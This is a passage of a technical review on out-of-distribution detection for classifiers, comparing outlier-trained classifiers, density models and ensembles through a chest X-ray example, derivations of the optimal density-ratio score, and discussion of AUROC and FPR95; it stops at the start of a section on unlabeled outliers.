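# Out-of-distribution detection with learned outlier classifiers, compared with density and ensemble methods

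## The detection problem, the three kinds of detector and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not resemble a classifier's training data, when the classifier receives them. A standard classifier spreads a total probability of one over a fixed list of classes, so it picks one of them even when the input belongs to none, and it often gives that class a high probability. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person can look at them or the system can fall back on a more cautious rule.

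There are three broad ways to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Engineers can train a model to tell ordinary inputs from a set of outliers, estimate how probable an input is under the ordinary data, or train several models and measure how much the models disagree. The outliers collected for training may look nothing like the ones that turn up later, which is a problem for the first method, although it seems the most direct.

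### A new disease in the X-ray queue

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) describes a hospital that is badly short of doctors. A classifier diagnoses chest X-rays as they come in. At the end of each week, a second system searches the week's images for signs of a disease that nobody has labelled yet. If a new virus starts to cause pneumonia, the classifier has no class for it and will diagnose these patients with a condition it knows. If the second system flags enough of their X-rays, specialists can examine and label the images and add them to the training data, after which both systems can learn the new disease.

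X-rays drawn from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). The new pneumonia is near OOD, because its images are also frontal chest X-rays and differ from those of known conditions only in small details. A holiday photograph uploaded by mistake would be far OOD. Researchers usually imitate the near case by training on some classes of a dataset and testing on the rest, and the far case by pairing unrelated datasets, such as images of animals and images of house numbers.

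The line between near and far OOD is not entirely settled. In the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in what the images show, while far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) kept this distinction for small images in its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5*. They found ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, too varied for this distinction, so they grouped its outlier sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD sets are therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined.

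A blurry X-ray of a familiar disease from an old machine looks different from the training images, but its correct label is still on the list. Zhang and colleagues count such inputs as ID, so by their convention a detector that flags this X-ray has made a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a formal definition, having found none in earlier work. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability mass lies in a region where the ID distribution has almost none. Their definition applies to pairs of input and label, but a detector receives only the input. In the extreme case that near OOD approaches, the new pneumonia would produce images identical to those of an old one. The pairs would not overlap, because their labels differ, but no detector could separate the images.

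Every detector gives each input $x$ a single numerical score $S(x)$, which is higher for inputs that look more ID. The detector accepts the input if $S(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and flags it otherwise. Many papers flip the sign and compute an "OOD score", which only reverses the comparison.

### The baseline that uses no outliers

The simplest score comes free with the classifier. For each of its $K$ classes a network computes a raw number $f_c(x)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

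$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities as the score. An X-ray with logits 4, 1 and 0 scores 0.94, while one with logits 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 scores 0.40, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag the second. The method assumes that a network will usually give a lower maximum probability to an input from a class it has never seen. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the score as a literal confidence, since a digit classifier can assign a very high probability to random noise. Detection only requires OOD inputs to score lower than ID inputs, even if both score high.

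The maximum softmax probability needs no outliers, no retraining and no computation beyond classification, so any method that needs more should outperform it. However, it discards the absolute size of the logits, since adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A common variant scores inputs by their energy, $-\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$, which keeps this information, as Shah (2026) explains in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*. Low energy marks an input as ID-like.

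### Three families of detector

An outlier classifier learns from ID data and a set of outliers together. In its plainest form it is a separate binary model whose output is the probability that an input is ID, and with enough data that output tracks how much likelier the input is under the ID data than under the outliers. Alternatively, engineers give the main classifier an extra class for "none of the above", or train it to be unsure about outliers. The best-known recipe of this last sort is Outlier Exposure (OE), from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For image and text classifiers they minimise

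$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss on the correct class $y$. The right-hand term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (0.5 for images and 1.0 for text in their experiments). If the two X-rays above were both outliers, the right-hand term would be 2.40 for the confident prediction and 1.11 for the hesitant one, compared with a minimum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. After training, the score is again the maximum softmax probability, so OE takes no more computation to run than the baseline, while a separate binary model adds one more pass through a network. Most of the extra work comes earlier, in finding the outliers and training on them. The main objection also concerns these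 outliers. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* advises against building a binary classifier directly, on the ground that example outliers never cover everything that could turn up.

Density-based detectors learn from ID data alone. Some fit a generative model to the inputs themselves and use the log-probability of a new input as its score. That takes a whole additional network, which Shah notes can be substantially more expensive than adapting a classifier when the data are complex. Others work on the classifier's features, the internal numbers $z(x)$ from which it computes its logits. The Mahalanobis detector belongs here. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, summarise its score as the distance to the closest class-conditional Gaussian. In the usual version each class $c$ has a mean $\mu_c$,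 all classes share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the score is

$$S(x) = -\min_c\, (z(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance by the spread of the ID features, so a shift of 5 counts for much more along a direction where their standard deviation is 1 than along one where it is 10. Fitting the detector takes one pass over the training data, and running it takes the classifier's normal pass plus $K$ distance calculations.

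Ensemble detectors use several classifiers, typically trained on the same ID data from different random starting points. The training data constrain the models' predictions on similar inputs, but the models can differ on other inputs, and the detector uses these differences. The score can come from the uncertainty of the averaged prediction or from disagreement between the members, and the two can give different results. For example, if one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5. The average is the same if both models give 0.5 and 0.5, but then they agree completely. Țifrea and colleagues measure disagreement by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two predictions, averaged over all pairs of models. It is 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. An ambiguous X-ray of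 a known disease might well produce the second pattern, which is an argument for using disagreement as the score.

Ensembles need the most computation at run time because every input goes through every member. A five-member ensemble needs five passes per input, and five training runs if each member is trained from scratch. Fine-tuning copies of one trained classifier can make training much shorter. Țifrea and colleagues do this in around five minutes on two GPUs for their standard image tests.

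### What the detector may know about outliers

A comparison between families of detectors can easily become a comparison between how much information each has about outliers. The softmax baseline, density models and plain ensembles need no outliers. But if the network was pretrained on a large collection of images, it may already have been trained on images similar to the test outliers.

Engineers can collect surrogate outliers, which are inputs they know to be OOD, and train on them in place of the unknown outliers of deployment. For the hospital, these might be X-rays of other body parts or ordinary photographs from the web. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* that the surrogates may match the real outliers poorly, and that someone has to remove any ID inputs from the set, which is slow.

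They propose to use wild data instead, the unlabeled inputs that pile up whenever a classifier is in service. Their model of it is a mixture,

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{ID}} + \pi\,P_{\text{OOD}}$$

where $\pi$ is the outlier fraction. If the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays in a week and $\pi$ is 0.05, the batch holds 50 images of the new pneumonia and 950 ordinary ones, with nothing to mark which is which. The attraction is obvious: these are the real outliers, for free. But a classifier trained naively to separate the archive from the week's batch receives 950 ordinary images under the heading "outlier". Katz-Samuels and colleagues also distinguish a stationary setting, in which later outliers come from the same distribution as those in the batch, from a non-stationary one, in which they do not. And there is a delay. The detector can learn about the new disease only after some patients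 with it have come through, so Țifrea and colleagues recommend their own method for weekly review and not for real-time alarms.

A detector's level of access to data does not determine which family it belongs to. Țifrea and colleagues' ensemble also learns from wild data. It gives the entire batch a different arbitrary label for each member, so the members come to disagree about the novel images.

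### Tuning on the test outliers

Most detectors have settings that someone has to choose. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a refinement of the softmax baseline with two settings: a temperature that divides the logits, and the size of a small perturbation to the input. For each outlier dataset, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 of its images to choose the best pair from ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes, then measured performance on the remaining images.

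The tuning images are separate from the test images, but they still give the detector a labelled sample of the disease it is supposed to discover, which no hospital would have. A rival with no such sample, or with one fixed setting for every kind of outlier, has a harder task, so a gap between the two may reflect the tuning as much as the method. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant for ODIN. That may hold for a method with two settings, but it is much less plausible for one that trains a whole network on the outliers, where access to the test distribution turns detection into ordinary supervised classification.

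Zhang and colleagues address this by keeping separate outliers for training, tuning and testing, with no test class appearing in either of the other sets. They acknowledge that the earlier OpenOOD did not always do this. Removing overlaps between image collections is laborious in itself, and some popular outlier sets contain images of the ID classes. Hendrycks and colleagues followed a similar rule for OE. They deleted from their surrogate set the images that also appear in the ID datasets, and chose $\lambda$ on validation outliers of other kinds.

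### AUROC and FPR95

The most common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is not (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the ID score of 0.6 rose to 0.7, the tie would count half and the AUROC would be 5.5/6, or 0.92. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5.

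AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. This makes it convenient but limits what a user can learn from it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold separates ID from OOD inputs. If every ID input scores 0.51 and every OOD input scores 0.50, the AUROC is perfect, but a small error in setting the threshold can ruin the detector.

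FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when $\tau$ is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. An FPR95 of 20% means that the detector accepts one OOD input in five while rejecting one ID input in twenty.

Whether that is good enough depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Take 10,000 X-rays, 1% of them OOD, and a detector with an FPR95 of 20%. It flags 80 of the 100 OOD images. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID images, which is 495. Of 575 flags, 80 are right, a precision of about 14%. Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would reach only 17% here, since the 495 false alarms follow from the choice of threshold. Published tests usually contain far more outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues use one OOD input for every five ID inputs, and Țifrea and colleagues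 use equal numbers. The same detector looks very different at those rates:

| OOD share of 10,000 inputs | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| One in six | 1,333 | 417 | 76% |
| Half | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in all three rows because neither depends on the proportion of new cases. A hospital that expects one new case in a hundred would have to move the threshold to reduce false alarms, and would miss more new cases as a result.

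### Which class is positive

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers differ. The definition above treats ID as positive. Other papers treat OOD as positive, which is reasonable because the detector is meant to find outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that AUROC is the same either way, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order. FPR95, however, changes with the swap. With OOD as positive, the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and the false positives are ID inputs flagged by mistake.

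| Source | Positive class | Held at 95% | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, *In or Out?* | ID | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted (FPR95) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | OOD | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged (FPR95) |
| Țifrea and colleagues | OOD | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs accepted (TNR@95) |

TNR@95, the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, is especially easy to misread. It equals 100% minus FPR95 when both measures treat the same class as positive, but not generally otherwise. The earlier detector, which flags 80% of OOD inputs while accepting 95% of ID inputs, has an FPR95 of 20% with ID as the positive class. To flag 95% of OOD inputs it needs a higher threshold, and how many ID inputs it then rejects depends on how the remaining outliers score. If they score only just above the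 old threshold, it rejects few additional ID inputs and the OOD-positive TNR@95 stays close to 95%. If they score as high as the most typical ID inputs, it rejects nearly all ID inputs and the TNR@95 falls towards zero. An FPR95 of 20% in an ID-positive paper is therefore compatible with a TNR@95 anywhere from 0 to 95% in an OOD-positive one, and there is no particular reason to expect the 80% that subtraction gives.

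The ID-positive version has a practical advantage because its threshold needs only ID data and does not change when the outliers do. The OOD-positive threshold requires a sample of the outliers and changes with every test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues stress that a deployed system must use one threshold for all of them.

Authors do not always state which class they treat as positive. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two versions without explanation. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) treats ID as positive, so it reports the FPR95 of Hendrycks and colleagues as FNR@95.

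## Theory: what a classifier trained on outliers estimates

A binary classifier trained on ID data and outliers can in principle achieve the best AUROC and FPR95 possible for any detector, as long as the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. The proof also shows what density models and Outlier Exposure estimate. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) provides most of the analysis, deriving the score that each of several detectors would produce with unlimited data.

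### From the loss to the density ratio

Let $p(x\mid\text{in})$ be the probability density of ID inputs at $x$ and $p(x\mid\text{out})$ the density of the training outliers. Let $p(\text{in})$ and $p(\text{out})$ be the shares of the two groups in training. The classifier outputs $q(x)$, its probability that $x$ is ID, and training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$p(\text{in})\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log q(x)\big] + p(\text{out})\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[-\log(1-q(x))\big]$$

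With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training can set $q(x)$ separately for every input, so we only need to look at one. Its contribution to the loss is $-a\log q - b\log(1-q)$, where $a = p(x\mid\text{in})\,p(\text{in})$ and $b = p(x\mid\text{out})\,p(\text{out})$. The derivative is $-a/q + b/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = a/(a+b)$. The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. By Bayes' rule it equals the probability that $x$ is ID:

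$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x\mid\text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x\mid\text{in})\,p(\text{in}) + p(x\mid\text{out})\,p(\text{out})} = p(\text{in}\mid x)$$

Now write $r(x) = p(x\mid\text{in})/p(x\mid\text{out})$ for the density ratio and $\lambda = p(\text{out})/p(\text{in})$ for the number of outliers per ID input. Dividing top and bottom by $p(x\mid\text{out})\,p(\text{in})$ gives

$$p(\text{in}\mid x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x)+\lambda}$$

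If X-ray A has a ratio $r$ of 1.5 and X-ray B has a ratio of 9, the ideal outputs are 0.6 and 0.9 when training uses equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers. With $\lambda = 20$ outliers for every ID input, they fall to 0.07 and 0.31. B still scores higher because $r/(r+\lambda)$ rises with $r$ for any positive $\lambda$. Engineers can therefore train on balanced batches even if they expect outliers to be rare in use. But they can't read the output as the probability that a deployed input is ID, and they need to set the threshold using the trained classifier's outputs.

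### Why the order of the scores is enough

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing a score $g(x)$ with $\phi(g(x))$, where $\phi$ is strictly increasing, doesn't change it. FPR95 doesn't change either, because the threshold moves from $\tau$ to $\phi(\tau)$ and the detector accepts the same inputs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove the converse for AUROC. If two scores give the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, they must order any two images the same way. Bitterwolf and colleagues call such scores equivalent. The result follows from the case where all ID data are copies of one image and all outliers are copies of another. The AUROC is then 0.5 if the two images score the same, and otherwise 1 or 0 depending on which scores higher, so two scores with the same AUROC must agree on the order of the images.

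Ranking inputs by the density ratio $r(x)$ separates ID data from outliers as well as any ranking can. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* from a result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Suppose one detector accepts every input with $r(x) \ge \tau$, and a second accepts a different set containing the same share of ID data. The inputs that only the first accepts contain as much ID data as those that only the second accepts, but the ratio is at least $\tau$ in the first group and below $\tau$ in the second. The first group therefore contains fewer outliers, so the second detector can't accept fewer outliers overall. At 95% of ID data, this gives the lowest possible FPR95. The same argument holds at every other percentage, so the density ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

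Even the best ranking of inputs separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution data poorly if the ratio of their densities barely varies across inputs, as when a new disease looks like an old one on X-rays.

### A density model as a classifier against noise

A density model trains on no outliers at all, but its score fits the same formula. Suppose the outliers were uniform noise, images in which every pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1. Their density is 1 everywhere, so the ratio is simply $p(x\mid\text{in})$ and the ideal classifier outputs

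$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{in})}{p(x\mid\text{in})+\lambda}$$

When the training outliers are uniform noise, the ideal classifier's probability that an input is in-distribution rises with $p(x\mid\text{in})$. A perfect density model therefore ranks inputs in the same order as that classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues think this partly explains why trained density models so often fail on images. A classifier that has only learned to distinguish cats from noise would probably be poor at distinguishing cats from dogs.

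This argument is about densities over pixels, but a density model can work in other spaces. According to *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ranking by ID density gives the best possible AUROC whenever the outliers are uniform in the space where the model measures density. It concludes that density estimation isn't fundamentally flawed for this task, since there are spaces in which it is optimal.

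Density scores depend on how the inputs are described. Suppose each input is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, with ID density $2x$. An input at 0.9 then scores far above one at 0.1. If we describe the same inputs by $z = x^2$, the ID density is 1 everywhere, so it can no longer rank them. The ratio of ID to outlier density stays the same. With outliers uniform in $x$, the ratio is $2x/1 = 2x$. Over $z$, those outliers have density $1/(2\sqrt{z})$, so the ratio is $2\sqrt{z} = 2x$. Any smooth, invertible change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

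Anyone who chooses the space for a density-based detector also chooses an outlier distribution, perhaps without noticing. Using the Mahalanobis detector roughly amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly over the classifier's feature space. That seems more sensible than assuming they are spread evenly over pixel space, but it is still a guess.

Some density methods make the guess explicit. Ren and colleagues (2019), whose method Bitterwolf and colleagues analyse, fit one generative model to the ID data and another to slightly corrupted copies of it. The score is the ratio of the two densities. An ideal classifier trained to separate the originals from the corrupted copies would output

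$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{in})}{p(x\mid\text{in})+\lambda\,p(x\mid\text{out})}$$

and this is the $r/(r+\lambda)$ from before, so it ranks inputs in the same order. The proof assumes that the corrupted copies have some density everywhere. In principle, then, the pair of generative models offers nothing that a classifier trained on the same two sets could not, and the classifier is easier to train.

Another reason to prefer the classifier is that any complicated factor shared by both densities, such as how smooth natural images tend to be, cancels in the ratio. The classifier never has to learn that factor, whereas a density model has to model it accurately. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) approximates the ratio directly, without estimating either density, to decide which pixels of an image belong to unknown objects. It uses a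 proxy set of outliers because the true set is unknown.

### Where ensembles stand

Ensembles do not fit this scheme, because disagreement between models depends on how well the training data determine the correct label. The density ratio depends only on how common an input is in each of the two distributions. Paplhám and colleagues point out that a classifier's uncertainty from lack of knowledge vanishes as the training set grows, while the density ratio does not change. This matters most for near OOD inputs in regions that also contain some ID data. With enough data, the ensemble's members will agree there even if most new inputs in that region are outliers.

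They tested the distinction on fourteen uncertainty methods, including ensembles. In one test, they estimated a model's regret, its excess error over the best possible predictor, using CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They then ranked the methods by how well their scores identified regret, and again by how well they detected OOD inputs. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD. On photographs of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were higher, 0.64 and 0.47. A method can evidently be good at finding a model's avoidable errors but mediocre at finding outliers. This shows only that the optimality proof above doesn't support using ensemble scores to detect outliers, not that ensembles detect them badly.

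### Three scores from labelled data

The analysis so far has not used class labels for the ID data. When labels are available, engineers usually train one network both to classify inputs and to recognise outliers. The loss and the way they read the output determine which of three scores they get. Let $p(k\mid x,\text{in})$ be the probability that an ID input $x$ belongs to class $k$, and let $M(x)$ be the largest of these probabilities.

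**An extra class.** The network gets $K+1$ outputs, with the last reserved for outliers, and training minimises

$$p(\text{in})\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log q_y(x)\big] + p(\text{out})\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[-\log q_{K+1}(x)\big]$$

This is ordinary classification with one more label, so the ideal outputs are the true probabilities of the labels. Each known class gets $p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in})$, and the extra class gets $1-p(\text{in}\mid x)$. One natural score is one minus the extra class's probability:

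$$s_1(x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)$$

Another is the largest probability among the $K$ known classes:

$$s_2(x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\,M(x)$$

An input gets a high $s_2$ only if both factors are high, meaning that it looks ID and clearly belongs to one class.

**Energy training.** This method, from Liu and colleagues (2020), pushes the energy $E(x)$ of the network's logits below a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ on ID data and above a higher margin $m_{\text{out}}$ on outliers. The loss is

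$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max\{0,E(x)-m_{\text{in}}\}^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max\{0,m_{\text{out}}-E(x)\}^2\big]\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ weighs the energy terms against classification. Adding a constant to all logits changes the energy but not the class probabilities, so the ideal network can satisfy both parts at once. Between the margins, the squared terms are smallest at a weighted average:

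$$E^*(x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\,m_{\text{in}} + \big(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\big)\,m_{\text{out}}$$

For example, with margins of −20 and −5, X-ray B would have an energy of −18.5 and A an energy of −14. The energy falls steadily as $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ rises. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that energy training is equivalent to $s_1$, although its loss does not look like a binary classifier's.

**Outlier Exposure.** OE has no output for outliers. At any single input, its loss sets the network a mixture of two targets: the true class probabilities, with weight $p(\text{in}\mid x)$, and $1/K$ for every class, with the remaining weight. Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the average target:

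$$q_k(x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

The score is the largest of these probabilities, which rearranges to

$$s_3(x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\left[M(x)-\frac1K\right]+\frac1K$$

The final $1/K$ does not affect the order because it is the same for every input. The $1/K$ inside the bracket does affect the order, and it makes $s_3$ depend more on the classifier's confidence than $s_2$ does.

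| Training | Loss on an outlier | Score | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | $-\log(1-q(x))$ | $q(x)$ | $s_1$ |
| Extra class | $-\log q_{K+1}(x)$ | $1-q_{K+1}(x)$ | $s_1$ |
| Extra class | $-\log q_{K+1}(x)$ | largest known-class probability | $s_2$ |
| Energy training | $\max\{0,m_{\text{out}}-E(x)\}^2$ | $-E(x)$ | same order as $s_1$ |
| Outlier Exposure | $-\frac1K\sum_k\log q_k(x)$ | largest class probability | $s_3$ |

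### An example where the scores disagree

Suppose the hospital's classifier has ten classes. X-ray A looks somewhat unusual but has a clear diagnosis, with $p(\text{in}\mid x) = 0.6$ and $M = 0.95$. X-ray B looks typical but could show either of two conditions, with $p(\text{in}\mid x) = 0.9$ and $M = 0.65$.

| Score | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.600 | 0.900 | B |
| $s_2$ | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.570 | 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 | B |
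| $s_3$ | 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.610 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.595 | A |

If later outliers resemble the training outliers, B should rank higher, because its density ratio is six times A's. OE ranks this pair incorrectly even with unlimited data. Subtracting 0.1 from $M$ reduces A's value by about a tenth and B's by nearly a sixth, which is just enough to swap them. With 20 classes the two would tie under $s_3$, and with more than 20 B would lead. The scores $s_2$ and $s_3$ are nearly the same for a classifier with hundreds of classes, but they can differ a great deal for one with two.

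The weight on the outliers matters as well. In OE's loss this weight plays the role of $\lambda$ in $r/(r+\lambda)$. It can't change the order under $s_1$, but under the other two scores it can, because they multiply $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ by something else. The same two X-rays, with ratios of 1.5 and 9, come out as follows:

| $\lambda$ | $s_2$ (A, B) | $s_3$ (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.713, 0.616 | 0.738, 0.621 |
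| 1 | 0.570, 0.585 | 0.610, 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.407, 0.532 | 0.464, 0.550 |

Both scores rank A first at $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that Hendrycks and colleagues used for images, and B first at $\lambda = 2$. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ approaches 1 for any input with some ID density, leaving only the confidence of an ordinary classifier. A small $\lambda$ should therefore lose much of the information that the outliers could provide. This fits one result from Bitterwolf and colleagues, in which the average FPR95 for OE on a 100-class image set fell from 52% at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 35% at $\lambda = 1$, though the weight made little difference on a ten-class set.

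### Coins and poker chips

Bitterwolf and colleagues also describe a case in which OE fails completely. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side differs by country and the other is common to all countries, and half of the photographs show the common side. The outliers are poker chips, which are easy to tell apart from coins.

The best possible classifier gives every country a probability of $1/K$ for a photograph of the common side. OE trains the network to give the same output for a poker chip. With ten countries, common sides and chips both score 0.1 under $s_3$, while national sides score 1. Half of the ID images therefore score higher than every chip and the other half tie with every chip, so the AUROC is 0.75. The FPR95 is 100%, because a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the coins also accepts all the chips.

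Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ separate the two groups perfectly. The common side gets an $s_2$ of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, while a chip gets 0. An extra-class network's outputs are enough to compute any of the three scores, but OE's outputs don't distinguish an ambiguous coin from something that is not a coin, so no later calculation can separate them.

Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but many contain images that even experts can't classify. These are the ID inputs that OE is most likely to flag by mistake.

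### Why include the classifier's confidence at all

$s_2$ multiplies $s_1$ by $M(x)$ because $s_1$ is optimal only for the training outliers. Suppose the hospital used holiday photographs as outliers when training its detector. X-rays of known diseases and of the new pneumonia would both get a $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ close to 1, so $s_1$ would hardly separate them. If the classifier is less sure about the new disease, with $M(x)$ at 0.5 instead of 0.95, $s_2$ still separates them. $M(x)$ does not depend on the choice of outliers, so it limits the damage from a bad choice.

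Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$ as the safest option when nobody knows what the outliers will look like. It handles the coins and keeps the classifier's confidence as a fallback. They leave open whether $s_2$ is fundamentally worse than $s_3$ in some cases.

Another argument for including confidence is that the optimality proof treats detection as a separate task. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best score changes when detection is coupled with the classifier's own task, as when a system should hold back both unknown inputs and inputs it would misclassify. The hospital might want a doctor to look at X-ray B, and then a detector that flags B is useful, even though the flag would count as an error under AUROC.

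### Outliers from another distribution

The theory's weakest point is its assumption that later outliers follow the same distribution as the training outliers. An invented example shows how badly the classifier can fail when they don't. The hospital's images are divided into sharp grey, hazy grey and colour. The surrogate outliers are web photographs, mostly in colour, but the new disease mainly produces hazy X-rays.

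| | Sharp grey | Hazy grey | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID X-rays | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Surrogate outliers | 5% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| New disease | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Ratio of ID to surrogates | 18 | 100 | 0 |

Hazy pictures are so rare among the surrogate web photographs that the ideal classifier ranks hazy X-rays as more likely to be ID than sharp ones. Its AUROC on the surrogates is 0.98, the highest possible with these three groups, but on the new disease it is 0.15, far worse than guessing. A simpler density detector, which ranks each group by how common it is among ID data, reaches 0.85 on the new disease. Density is not always better, however. If the new disease produced only sharp images, the classifier's AUROC would be 0.55 and the density detector's 0.45.

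*GradPCA* (2025) includes a "no free lunch" theorem: for any fixed detector and any ID distribution, there is some distribution of outliers on which the detector does no better than random guessing. One can construct such a distribution by choosing outliers that the detector flags no more often than it flags ID inputs. The theorem applies equally to density models and ensembles, so it is not an argument against training on outliers in particular. It rules out a detector that works for all outliers, but it doesn't determine which method works best on the outliers that are likely to occur.

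One way around the theorem is to flag only inputs outside the support, the region where ID data can occur. The best such rule is the same for all outliers, as *GradPCA* points out, but it can't catch outliers inside the region. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the ID and OOD regions overlap. It constructs detectors for cases where the regions are separate and either all the ID distributions or all the OOD distributions have densities that don't change too abruptly. The assumption of separate regions is a poor fit for the new pneumonia, because its X-rays may look much like those of known diseases.

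### Finite data and easy shortcuts

Even for the training outliers, the results describe an ideal solution that real networks may never get near. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence to it can be arbitrarily slow, and that a method's built-in tendencies can matter more than its ideal solution. Two detectors that are equivalent in theory can therefore behave very differently. In one of their tests, a classifier trained against noise separated images of animals and vehicles from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.71, while the density from a generative model reached 0.21.

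The formula for $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ is also undefined at inputs where both training densities are zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore suggest choosing an outlier distribution with nonzero density everywhere. Uniform noise meets this condition, but a sample from it has a negligible chance of resembling a natural image, so training on a finite number of samples barely constrains the network's behaviour on real photographs. The derivation also assumes that every outlier label is correct, which isn't true of wild data.

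Outliers that are too easy to recognise cause a similar problem. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new OOD inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that even a difference in how images were resized could have this effect. When the ID images were resized with one method and the outliers with another, the binary classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but failed to generalise to other outliers. The loss of such a network is already close to its minimum, so further training on the same images would do little to correct it.

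## Theory: what unlabeled outliers can and cannot teach

Most images in the hospital's weekly batch are ordinary, so a classifier trained to separate the batch from the archive learns from many wrong labels. These labels don't harm the ranking when data is unlimited, but with only a few thousand images they can make the new disease almost undetectable.

### Why a mixture keeps the ranking

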